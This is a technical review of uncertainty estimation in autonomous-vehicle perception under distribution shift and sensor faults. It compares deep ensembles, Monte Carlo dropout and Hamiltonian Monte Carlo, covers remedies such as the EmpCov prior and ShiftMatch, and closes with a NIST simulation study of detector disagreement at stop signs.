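In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019) compared deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on street scenes. They trained only on computer-generated scenes and tested on real recordings, a distribution shift with no sensor fault. One task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. It used 2,975 synthetic training images and 500 real test images from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded mainly in German cities. The other task was to estimate the distance at every pixel from a camera image and sparse LiDAR points.

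Both methods averaged the same number of predictions, up to 16 networks or dropout runs when predicting classes and up to 32 when predicting distances. Gustafsson and colleagues trained 26 networks for classes and 33 for distances and drew many ensembles from them, so they could also report how much the results varied.

The first uncertainty measure tests whether the most uncertain pixels also have the largest errors. It removes pixels in order of uncertainty and compares the remaining error with the error left after removing them in order of actual error. Ensembles did better than dropout on this measure for distances, and both methods improved with more predictions. However, a method can rank pixels well and still be poorly calibrated.

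The methods differed more clearly in calibration. For distances, calibration improved with more networks in the ensemble but worsened with more dropout runs. For classes, small ensembles were clearly overconfident and large ones slightly underconfident, while dropout stayed somewhat overconfident.

Gustafsson and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5, switching off half of the units in the affected layers. They acknowledge that careful tuning might let dropout match ensembles on particular tasks. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that a higher dropout rate improved calibration but lowered accuracy, so tuning may improve one only at the expense of the other. The final rate in that study was 0.1.

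### Rain, fog and unusual objects

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested ensembles of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs on road images with real and artificial shifts. They cropped images from public driving datasets so that each crop had one main object, then trained one set of networks to classify the object and another to draw a box around it. The seven classes included cars, pedestrians and traffic signs. The real shifts were winter weather in Canada and "corner cases" such as concrete mixers and people sitting down. The artificial shifts were fog and rain, each added to ordinary test images at two strengths.

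The results below are for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three network types they tried.

| Test images | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, dropout | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Real winter weather | 92.8% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Corner cases | 89.5% | 91.3% | 85.4% | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.067 |
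| Heavy artificial fog | 83.0% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Heavy artificial rain | 72.9% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

The ensemble was the most accurate in every condition, although its lead in heavy fog was only 1.2 points. Dropout was less accurate than a single ordinary network in the last three conditions. The winter and corner-case images contain only vehicles and pedestrians, so accuracy on them is not directly comparable with accuracy on the seven-class sets.

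Unlike in the CIFAR-10 tests, uncertainty grew almost as fast as error here. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so the ensemble's average confidence was between 95.0% and 97.2% on ordinary images and between 76.2% and 78.8% in heavy rain. It fell by 16 to 21 points, while accuracy fell by 18.6 points. Even the single network stayed fairly well calibrated.

The varied training set may be part of the reason. About 7.5% of its images showed rain, and Diet and colleagues also altered images artificially during training. This variety cannot explain everything, because only 36 of about 25,000 training images showed fog. The calibration error was largest for corner cases, although they were much easier to classify than images with heavy rain. There were only 438 corner cases, so chance probably accounts for some of that error.

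The ensemble's bounding boxes usually overlapped the true boxes best, but in heavy rain they did no better than a single network's. Dropout's box uncertainty was better calibrated on ordinary images, with an ECE of 0.171 compared with 0.299 for the ensemble. In heavy rain the ensemble was better calibrated, at 0.281 compared with 0.296 for dropout. The networks did not output a variance for their boxes, so all the uncertainty came from the spread between predictions. This leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by a car's blurred outline, which may be why the ensemble was poorly calibrated even in good conditions.

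Diet and colleagues also collected 500 images of objects from outside the seven classes, such as traffic cones and animals. They used these only to test the boxes, so the benchmark does not show whether an uncertain classification would reveal that an object is unfamiliar. Cropping also removes the task of finding objects, so the benchmark does not test whether a network would overlook a pedestrian in a whole scene.

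### Detection in fog and other recent tests

*GroupEnsemble* (March 2026) is the best recent evidence on this question. It compared detectors that process whole street scenes, using Cityscapes and a version of it with artificial fog. Calibration error is given in percent for detections with confidence above 0.3. Arrows show the change from clear images to fog.

| Method | mAP | Calibration error | Time per image |
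|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 37.8 → 26.1 | 11.8 → 17.1 | 10.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 38.5 → 26.4 | 10.9 → 14.6 | 18.4 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 38.8 → 26.4 | 9.8 → 12.1 | 53.4 ms |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 39.2 → 26.6 | 10.4 → 14.0 | 18.4 ms |

Fog reduced every method's accuracy by about a third, and the deep ensemble's lead over a single detector shrank from 1.0 point to 0.3. Its advantage in calibration grew, because fog raised calibration error by 2.3 points for the ensemble, 3.7 for dropout and 5.3 for the single detector. For all three, uncertainty still rose less than error did. On current evidence, a deep ensemble in fog gives a planner more reliable confidence scores but hardly any additional correct detections. The calibration measure also does not count missed objects, so a pedestrian missed by every network does not affect it.

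The ensemble takes five times as long as one detector but has only about twice as many parameters, which suggests that its members share some weights. If so, fully separate networks might differ more from one another and do somewhat better.

Results are more mixed when networks assign a class to each pixel. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) compared four-network ensembles with 10 dropout runs on MUAD, a dataset of simulated driving scenes. Deep ensembles were best on most measures, including most of those for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They were not best on calibration, which the developers attribute to how they altered the training images. BatchEnsemble, an approximation of an ensemble that needs less computation, had the fewest false alarms when detecting unfamiliar pixels but was the worst at labelling familiar ones.

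*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that map vehicles from above. Dropout and ensembles labelled familiar scenes about as well as the competing methods but were the worst at marking unfamiliar pixels. The competing methods had an advantage because they could train on stand-in examples of unfamiliar objects. This may be a practical reason to give a vehicle a separate detector for unfamiliar objects instead of relying on an ensemble to detect them.

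### Could one larger network do the same?

A five-network ensemble has five times as many weights as one network, so the comparisons above may partly reflect the effect of size. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger single network can provide the same benefits.

In tests of 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, a single network's accuracy on ordinary images closely predicted its accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend. An ensemble does better on shifted images because it is better in general, and a single network that is equally good on ordinary images should do about as well. In one matched pair, an ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on shifted ones.

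They also examined disagreement, which they separate from the uncertainty of the individual networks:

ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the networks + disagreement

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If five networks all give a probability of 0.5 that an object is a pedestrian, their average uncertainty is 0.5 and their disagreement adds 0, for a total of 0.5. If they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the total is still 0.5, but 0.316 is the networks' average uncertainty and 0.184 comes from their disagreement.

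Disagreement between the networks rose on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted ones. Disagreement therefore added little information beyond the networks' own uncertainty. They advise caution in treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, and they don't regard the networks as true samples from a Bayesian posterior. More exact Bayesian averaging is not a simple fix, because it can do worse on corrupted inputs.

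Ovadia and colleagues had already tested the effect of size in 2019 and got a different result. They doubled the number of filters in each layer, which roughly quadruples the weights, and found no gain in accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion. This is evidence against the idea that any larger network can replace an ensemble. It does not refute Abe and colleagues, because their claim is about single networks that match the ensemble on ordinary images, and Ovadia and colleagues did not choose their wide networks to meet that condition.

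Abe and colleagues concede that a single network that matches an ensemble is not always easy to train, while adding networks dependably improves performance. Their calibration result also relies on a variant of ECE, because ordinary ECE on familiar images hardly predicted ECE on shifted ones. In fog, the ensemble's small lead in accuracy nearly vanished, which fits their argument about accuracy. The ensemble's better calibration might be a real advantage, but the comparison included no larger single detector to test that.

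Ensembles may be even harder to justify for large pre-trained models. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to reach similar solutions, so averaging them brings little improvement. It proposes pairing a large model with a smaller "sidekick" instead.

### Fitting several networks into a vehicle's time limit

If one network takes t milliseconds and the vehicle needs a result within T, a single processor can run at most T/t networks one after another. Lee and colleagues' car had 50 milliseconds for each command. One detector took 10.7 milliseconds in *GroupEnsemble*, so four would fit within that limit and a fifth would finish slightly late. MoME took 274 milliseconds per frame, so five copies would need about 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 41 metres. Running the copies in parallel on five processors could avoid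 the added delay, but would need about five times the hardware and power.

A vehicle gains little from very large ensembles. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five provided most of the benefit. Monte Carlo dropout needs less memory because it stores only one network, but it isn't necessarily faster. If every dropout run passes through the whole network, the 20 runs that Diet and colleagues used require four times as much computation as their five-network ensemble.

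They also tested forms of dropout that need less computation because they run the large feature extractor once and repeat only the final layers. Applying dropout directly after the feature extractor worked well for classification in rain and fog but gave poor uncertainty estimates for bounding boxes. The best place for dropout therefore depends on the task and even on the kind of shift, which is unknown in advance.

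Ensemble members can also share layers. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (August 2026) describes deep ensembles as a gold standard but uses a "sub-ensemble", which needs fewer computing resources because it duplicates only part of the network. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) likewise describes repeated runs and multiple models as demanding for small onboard computers.

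Another way to save computation is a cascade, which runs further networks only when the first result is not clear enough. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) argues that this can make an ensemble more efficient than a single model. However, the saving is an average. In heavy rain, many images may need every network, and the vehicle's computer must still meet the time limit.

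### One network per video frame

A vehicle's camera records the same object in many frames, so an ensemble can run a different network on each frame. Bodin and Meding (2023), in *Predictive Performance and Calibration of Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, ran one of five networks on each frame and averaged its output with the latest outputs of the other four. This takes the same computation as one network, a fifth of what an ordinary five-network ensemble needs. The software has to track each object from frame to frame so that it averages outputs for the same object.

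The spread ensemble was tested on traffic signs in 11-frame video sequences. It was about as accurate as the ordinary ensemble and more accurate than a single network or dropout. On rare signs, it did better than the ordinary ensemble. Calibration on ordinary images was similar for the two ensembles and worse for dropout.

The results on degraded images are less clear. Bodin and Meding reduced brightness, saturation and contrast in steps. They conclude that the spread ensemble stayed better calibrated than a single network, but also write that no model was clearly better or worse in this test. Every model became more uncertain on signs outside the trained classes, although some of those signs closely resembled familiar ones.

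A fault that lasts a few frames affects the two kinds of ensemble differently. Suppose each network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.9 on a good frame and 0.1 on a bad one, and glare degrades frames 2 to 4.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spread ensemble | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

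With a threshold of 0.5, both ensembles miss the sign in three frames. The ordinary ensemble misses it in frames 2 to 4, during the glare, while the spread ensemble misses it in frames 4 to 6, two of which come after the glare has gone. If the glare lasted only two frames, the spread ensemble would not miss the sign, because three of its five outputs would always come from good frames.

The same delay applies to real changes. A pedestrian who steps into view would not cross the threshold until the third frame. At 20 frames per second, this is a tenth of a second later than with an ordinary ensemble, or 3 metres of travel at 30 metres per second. Traffic signs don't appear this suddenly, so they are a favourable test for the method.

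Disagreement between networks also means something different in the spread ensemble. During the glare, all the networks in the ordinary ensemble output 0.1, so they agree and raise no alarm. The spread ensemble combines outputs from good and bad frames, so its networks disagree, which could reveal the fault. But a pedestrian stepping into view would cause the same disagreement, so software could not tell a fault from a real event by this signal alone. With mud on the lens, the disagreement would fade within five frames, once every network had processed a muddy image.

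## Why Bayesian averaging can do worse on corrupted inputs

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout use a handful of weight settings in place of the full Bayesian average. Two studies from 2021 found that a more exact average was the most accurate method on clean photographs but did worse than a single ordinary network on some corrupted ones. This is surprising because a more exact average covers more of the networks that fit the training data, which seems like it should help with noise or fog.

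### Sampling the posterior at great expense

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of weights from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides across a landscape shaped by the posterior probability. Given enough time, its samples follow the exact posterior, which faster methods do not guarantee. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues applied HMC to a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's AI chips. All 720 samples together needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for one ordinary network. They wanted a reference for what exact averaging would do and did not propose HMC for practical use.

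| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |

The corrupted column is an average over the 16 distortions, at five strengths, that Ovadia and colleagues tested. HMC and the single network tied on that average, since the difference between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. At high strengths the single network was better. Under the strongest pixelation it scored 69%, while HMC scored 44%. A less exact sampler that needs much less compute reached 78.8% on the corrupted images, so averaging over sampled networks does not always cause the problem.

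Two months later, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause using smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their single network approximates the weights with the highest posterior density, which ordinary training with regularisation aims to find. The table gives accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST, where guessing would score about 10%.

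| Test images | One network | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 34.8% |

With a convolutional network, one version of HMC did no better than guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while a deep ensemble of 10 networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

### Pixels that are always black

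The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If x₁ is always 0, the product w₁x₁ is 0 for any w₁, so this weight has no effect on how well the network fits the training data. The posterior is proportional to the fit multiplied by the prior. If the prior treats w₁ as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

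p(w₁, other weights | data) = p(w₁) × p(other weights | data)

The posterior for w₁ is therefore the same as its prior, and more images with black corners would not narrow it. HMC correctly draws w₁ at random from this distribution.

Ordinary training looks for the single most probable set of weights. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation α, centred on zero, this means minimising

training error + (sum of all squared weights) / (2α²)

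The weight w₁ appears only in the second term, which is smallest when w₁ is 0. Regularisation therefore sets w₁ to 0, while HMC leaves it random.

This makes no difference until a fault lights up the corners. Suppose a linear model has 100 always-zero pixels and a prior standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. The model's output gains the term

0.5 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀)

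Across models sampled from the posterior, each pixel adds 0.5² × 1² = 0.25 to the variance of the score, so the 100 pixels together add 25, a standard deviation of 5. The fault doesn't change the regularised model's score, because all 100 of its weights are 0. If the correct score is 3 and any positive score means "pedestrian", the fault turns the score negative in about 27% of the sampled models.

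### Inputs that always vary together

Deleting pixels that are always zero would remove only one case of this problem. Izmailov and colleagues prove that it occurs whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation, for example when two inputs are always equal.

If two distance sensors always agree in training, a linear model that must output the distance they measure can fit the data perfectly with any two weights that sum to 1. Regularisation gives 0.5 and 0.5, the pair with the smallest sum of squares. The posterior also fixes the sum at 1, but the difference between the weights still varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.4 if each weight's prior has a standard deviation of 1. A typical sample is 1.2 and −0.2.

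| Sensor readings | Regularised model | Sampled model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m and 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| 21 m and 19 m | 20 m | 21.4 m |
| 20 m and 0 m | 10 m | 24 m |

The second row shows the kind of disturbance the proof covers. The readings move apart while their average stays the same, so the change doesn't affect the regularised model's predictions. In the third row, one sensor has failed, which also changes the average, and both models are badly wrong. Regularisation protects only against changes in directions that never varied in training, and a failed sensor usually changes the readings in other directions too.

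In images, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the differences between them vary little. To test the theory on MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues sorted the directions in the data by how much the training images vary along them. HMC's weights had almost exactly the prior's spread along the directions with the least variation, while the single network's were close to zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions reduced HMC's performance but hardly affected the single network's. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

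A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so the training data constrain every filter weight even if the corners are black. The network is instead vulnerable to inputs that break linear relations among the pixels in each patch the filter covers. Noise breaks these relations, but shifting the whole image preserves them. This fits the results, in which HMC did comparatively well on shifted and rotated digits and poorly on noisy ones.

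### Why the errors do not average out

In the linear example, the random term is positive as often as it is negative, so averaging over many sampled models still gives 3, the regularised model's score, and only the spread of the scores grows. If neural networks were linear, exact averaging would not harm the average prediction.

However, most networks pass each neuron's sum through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with 0. Suppose a neuron's sum should be −3, so its output should be 0, and a fault adds 5 in half of the sampled networks and subtracts 5 in the other half. The sums become 2 and −8, so the outputs are 2 and 0, with an average of 1. If the fault is twice as strong, the outputs are 7 and 0, with an average of 3.5. ReLU blocks only the negative errors, so the average output depends on pixels that contain no information about the scene. Later layers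 then process these false signals with weights that fit only normal signals.

Izmailov and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, when a fault makes a formerly black pixel bright enough, the class a sampled network chooses no longer depends on the rest of the image. It depends only on the network's weights, so averaging such networks cannot recover the right answer.

The April study by Izmailov and colleagues had already tested individual samples on MNIST images with strong noise. A single HMC sample was only about 20% accurate, while a single ordinary network was nearly 60% accurate. Averaging HMC samples makes up for their individual weakness on clean images, but it could not close the gap on noisy ones.

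Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network with small weights in the unused directions. Monte Carlo dropout avoids it because all its runs use one such network. The result therefore can't be used to predict how the Bayesian networks in Lee and colleagues' car would behave, since those networks used dropout. Deep ensembles avoid the problem whether or not they count as Bayesian, because they leave out most of the posterior.

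This protection depends on how the networks are trained. Without regularisation, a weight that makes no difference on the training data stays at its random starting value. Starting values are usually small, so the unregularised networks in the June study were still fairly robust. Larger starting values made them less accurate on most corruptions.

### A prior based on the covariance of the data

If the prior's spread causes the errors, a narrower prior in the unused directions should reduce them. The June study proposed such a prior for the first layer, called EmpCov:

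first-layer weights ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s², the prior variance of the weights is αs² + ε. For a pixel that is always zero in the training data, the prior variance is just ε. With ε = 0.0001, the random term in the 100-pixel example would have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 5. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the image patches.

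The prior helped most with noise. It raised HMC's accuracy with the convolutional network on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it brought HMC roughly level with deep ensembles.

The EmpCov prior did little for MNIST images with fog or changed brightness. These corruptions shift the average pixel value, and adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. Izmailov and colleagues wrote a second prior that keeps this sum near zero. This prior helped greatly with fog and brightness but not with Gaussian noise. Under reduced contrast on CIFAR-10, HMC with EmpCov still did worse than a single network.

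EmpCov also failed when ten pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not in testing. A convolutional network scored 64.3% with the ordinary prior and 64.4% with EmpCov, compared with 73.0% for a deep ensemble. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

The reverse error is also possible, because an input that varies little can still be important. In image patches, the least variable directions mostly represent fine detail, and a distant pedestrian is almost entirely fine detail. A vehicle developer would have to check that the prior does not make distant pedestrians harder to detect.

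### Replies and later tests

Wang and Aitchison (2022) objected in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* that EmpCov only matched the performance of deep ensembles and acts only on the first layer, whereas complex corruptions may need correction in later layers. Their method, ShiftMatch, leaves the trained weights unchanged. During use, it adjusts the features in every layer so that their mean and covariance across a batch of corrupted images match those from training. For example, if a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but 6 and 1 in a foggy batch, ShiftMatch would change a foggy value of 7 to 12, because each is one standard deviation above its mean.

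On the most strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ShiftMatch raised the accuracy of the HMC samples from the April study by 24.6 points and that of a deep ensemble by 12.4. Wang and Aitchison present ShiftMatch as perhaps the first Bayesian method to beat plain deep ensembles convincingly. But HMC and the ensemble performed about equally when both used ShiftMatch, so the correction only made up for HMC's disadvantage. A simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel achieved most of these gains, adding 21.9 points for HMC and 10.6 for the ensemble.

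ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with similar corruption, and the ImageNet test used 1,000 at a time. A car's camera could collect that many in under a minute, but they would all show much the same scene. If the car had just entered a tunnel, the method could adjust for the darkness as if it were a sensor fault.

Later work has confirmed the weakness. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) tested a new sampler whose predictions on CIFAR-10 closely resemble HMC's. The sampler was competitive under mild corruption but became the least accurate method as corruption grew, and deep ensembles beat it at every corruption strength. HMC was generally the worst in that comparison. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large evaluation of cheaper Bayesian methods, describes the problem as one with certain types of shift, which is a narrower claim than that Bayesian averaging does worse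 in general.

### From small pictures to a vehicle's camera

All these experiments classified small pictures or, in one case, short texts, and none involved a vehicle, so applying the result to a stuck camera pixel is an inference. A pixel stuck at white breaks the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels, which is the more general form of the problem. It differs from an input that is always zero in training and then becomes nonzero, because a pixel in a road camera takes many values during training. Convolutional filters are small, so a single stuck pixel disturbs only a few of their outputs, and electrical noise across the whole sensor would probably be worse.

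The argument may apply more directly to networks that receive a short list of numbers, such as the GPS state in Lee and colleagues' car. On a flat track some of those numbers hardly vary, and redundant sensors supply numbers that always agree.

The training data were also unusually uniform. Both 2021 studies trained without artificially altered images, because these are hard to fit into the Bayesian calculation. Adding noise to the training images would make the unused directions vary, so the data would constrain their weights and the posterior would narrow. The effect might therefore be much weaker in a perception network trained on altered images, as Diet and colleagues did with their road images, but neither 2021 study tested that.

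### Lower accuracy and useful alarms

A method that is less accurate on corrupted images could still be better at detecting faults. In the 100-pixel example, the sampled models disagree by several points when the fault lights up the pixels, and software could use that disagreement to raise an alarm. The members of a deep ensemble all have weights near zero for those pixels, so they continue to agree on the correct answer, but the camera failure goes undetected. EmpCov reduces the sampled models' disagreement a hundredfold, which removes most of the warning signal along with the errors.

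Some evidence suggests that HMC is good at detecting unfamiliar images. In an April study, Izmailov and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on two sets of unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Mahalanobis method was designed for this task.

| Method | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
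|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

Wang and Aitchison found a larger lead for the HMC samples on images of house numbers, 0.874 to 0.788. In both studies, these images were clean and came from other datasets, so the scores do not show whether HMC would detect a noisy or dirty camera.

Izmailov and colleagues argue against excusing the loss of accuracy in this way. In their view, a good measure of uncertainty should not be close to its maximum for an image that is still clearly recognisable, and deep ensembles improve both accuracy and detection. HMC's probabilities were also much worse than a deep ensemble's under strong corruption, by both calibration error and log-likelihood. This is a serious problem for a planner that relies on the probabilities, but less so for an alarm, which only requires the spread to be reliably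 larger on faulty images than on clean ones.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) changed the prior to improve uncertainty estimates. Their prior depends on both the training data and the new inputs, and it increases uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. To prepare the method for shifts, they draw small random samples from the training set, each with a slightly different mix of examples. A pixel that is black in every training image is also black in every sample, so a new sensor fault, such as one that lights that pixel, would be a hard test for the method.

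A vehicle may not need a Bayesian network to detect faults in pixels that are always zero in the training images. Software can record the directions in which the training images hardly vary and measure how far each new image deviates along them. This check would catch the 100 lit pixels directly, and the vehicle could keep a deep ensemble for recognising objects.

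## A government test of detector disagreement in fog and low light

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used disagreement between detectors to study how well a car recognises a stop sign in bad conditions. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, they ran five object detectors on the same camera images and recorded how far from the sign the detectors became confident.

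Most of the tests took place in the CARLA simulator. Fog and darkness degraded the camera's images, and altered stop signs caused a distribution shift. In other tests, a parked vehicle or a tree covered part of the sign, which is not a sensor fault. None of the tests included a complete camera failure.

### From five scores to a mean and a standard deviation

The detectors are YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR with different feature extractors, and RT-DETR, a faster design derived from DETR. They date from 2020 to 2024. All five were trained on COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs.

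For each image, every detector gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that it has found a stop sign. The software replaces any score below 0.20 with 0, then calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five scores:

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅) / 5

σ = √[ ((p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p₅ − μ)²) / 5 ]

Suppose the raw scores are 0.82, 0.76, 0.64, 0.19 and 0.12. The last two become 0, so the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.37. Without the cutoff, the mean would be 0.51 and the standard deviation 0.29, so here the cutoff increases the apparent disagreement. If all five scores lie between 0.10 and 0.19, the cutoff removes any apparent disagreement, because every score becomes 0, the same result as for an empty road.

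The mean must reach 0.75 to pass the test, so nearly all five detectors must agree. If one detector misses the sign, the other four must average at least 0.94. If two miss it, the mean cannot exceed 0.60, even when the other three are certain. Vassilev and colleagues chose a high threshold to limit false alarms, but a car using this rule would not brake for a stop sign that only three of its five detectors had found.

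The study presents both thresholds as choices for this scenario, not general safety limits. NIST's *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, a 2026 project page, likewise leaves acceptable limits to regulators and industry. The study does not measure calibration, so a mean of 0.75 does not necessarily mean a 75% chance that the sign is there.

### How much road the car needs

The mean has to reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance of the sign, and it has to stay there. Stopping distance is the distance travelled during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

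stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here, s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction coefficient of the road. At 30 miles per hour (48.29 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the results in metres are as follows.

| Surface | Friction | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 25.8 |
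| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 | 37.3 | 50.7 |

Wet asphalt triples the braking distance and nearly doubles the total stopping distance. But the study uses a 25.55-metre limit in all its simulated tests, including those in heavy rain. If the detectors became confident 30 metres from the sign on a wet road, the approach would pass the test, but the car would stop about 21 metres beyond the sign. The simulated readings that Vassilev and colleagues quote begin at 43.55 metres, so they do not show whether the detectors could meet the wet-road limit even in good visibility.

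The dry limit is lenient too. The paper describes the calculation as one for a comfortable stop, but a friction of 0.75 in this formula means braking at about 7.2 metres per second squared, more than twice the 3.4 that TxDOT, the Texas transport department, assumes when it designs roads. At TxDOT's rate, with the same one-second reaction, the car would need about 40 metres. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance* also allows the driver 2.5 seconds to react, which raises the total to 60 metres. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) estimates 32 metres for an average driver.

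One second is a typical human reaction time. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California, and up to 8 seconds when the system hands control back to a person. At this speed, the car travels another 13.4 metres for each extra second.

### Two thousand simulated approaches

In every simulated test, the car drives towards the sign at a constant 30 miles per hour. The first set has 972 scenarios. It combines three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction (3⁵ = 243 combinations) with four arrangements around the sign: nothing in the way, an ambulance hiding a little of it, an ambulance hiding more of it, and a fire engine parked behind it as camouflage. The second set has 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather, further obstacles such as trees, poles and pedestrians, and changes such as graffiti and altered sign colours.

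In clear weather with nothing in the way, the mean passed 0.75 well before the limit and kept rising, while the standard deviation shrank. Thicker fog lowered confidence in all four arrangements, and Vassilev and colleagues report that fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of the weather conditions.

The published evidence for that ranking comes from YOLOv8 alone, although they report similar trends for the other detectors. Their map of fog against sun height plots a standard deviation, which is highest in dense fog at night. Because the formula above measures disagreement between the five detectors, the map must instead show how much YOLOv8's own confidence varied across the tests.

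For the full ensemble, the paper describes eight simulated failures in detail. Percentages are simulator settings, and the distances and means are approximate.

| Test | Conditions | Sign | Mean at 25.55 m | Finally reaches 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day | Behind ambulance | 0 | 13.5 m |
| 325 | Night, 67% rain | Behind ambulance | Near 0 | 12.5 m |
| 330 | Day, 67% rain, 33% cloud | Behind ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
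| 689 | Night, 33% rain, 33% fog, 67% cloud | Behind ambulance | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Dusk, 100% rain, 57% fog, 100% cloud | Behind tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| 438 | Clear day | Altered | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 690 | Sun low and straight ahead | Altered | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | Low sun, 71% fog | Altered | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In test 117, the detectors recognised the sign far too late even in perfect weather. The car would have been level with the sign by the time it reacted, and would have stopped about 12 metres past it. A car travelling at 19 miles per hour could have stopped in time on a dry road. Adding rain, fog or darkness to the same scene delayed detection by only another 1 to 2.5 metres, so the ambulance caused most of the delay.

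Fog had a clearer effect on the altered sign. At the stopping limit, the mean was 0.40 on a clear day but 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. Test 690 is harder to interpret because its sun is set 10 degrees below the horizon, which the paper treats as night in the first set and as severe glare here.

Some of these failures were close. The mean of 0.70 in test 156 shows that at least four of the five detectors found the sign, since three could contribute at most 0.60. A rule that required three detections would have made the car brake there. The larger problem in that test was that the mean was unstable. It rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell below it again, so a planner that followed the mean directly might start braking and then stop.

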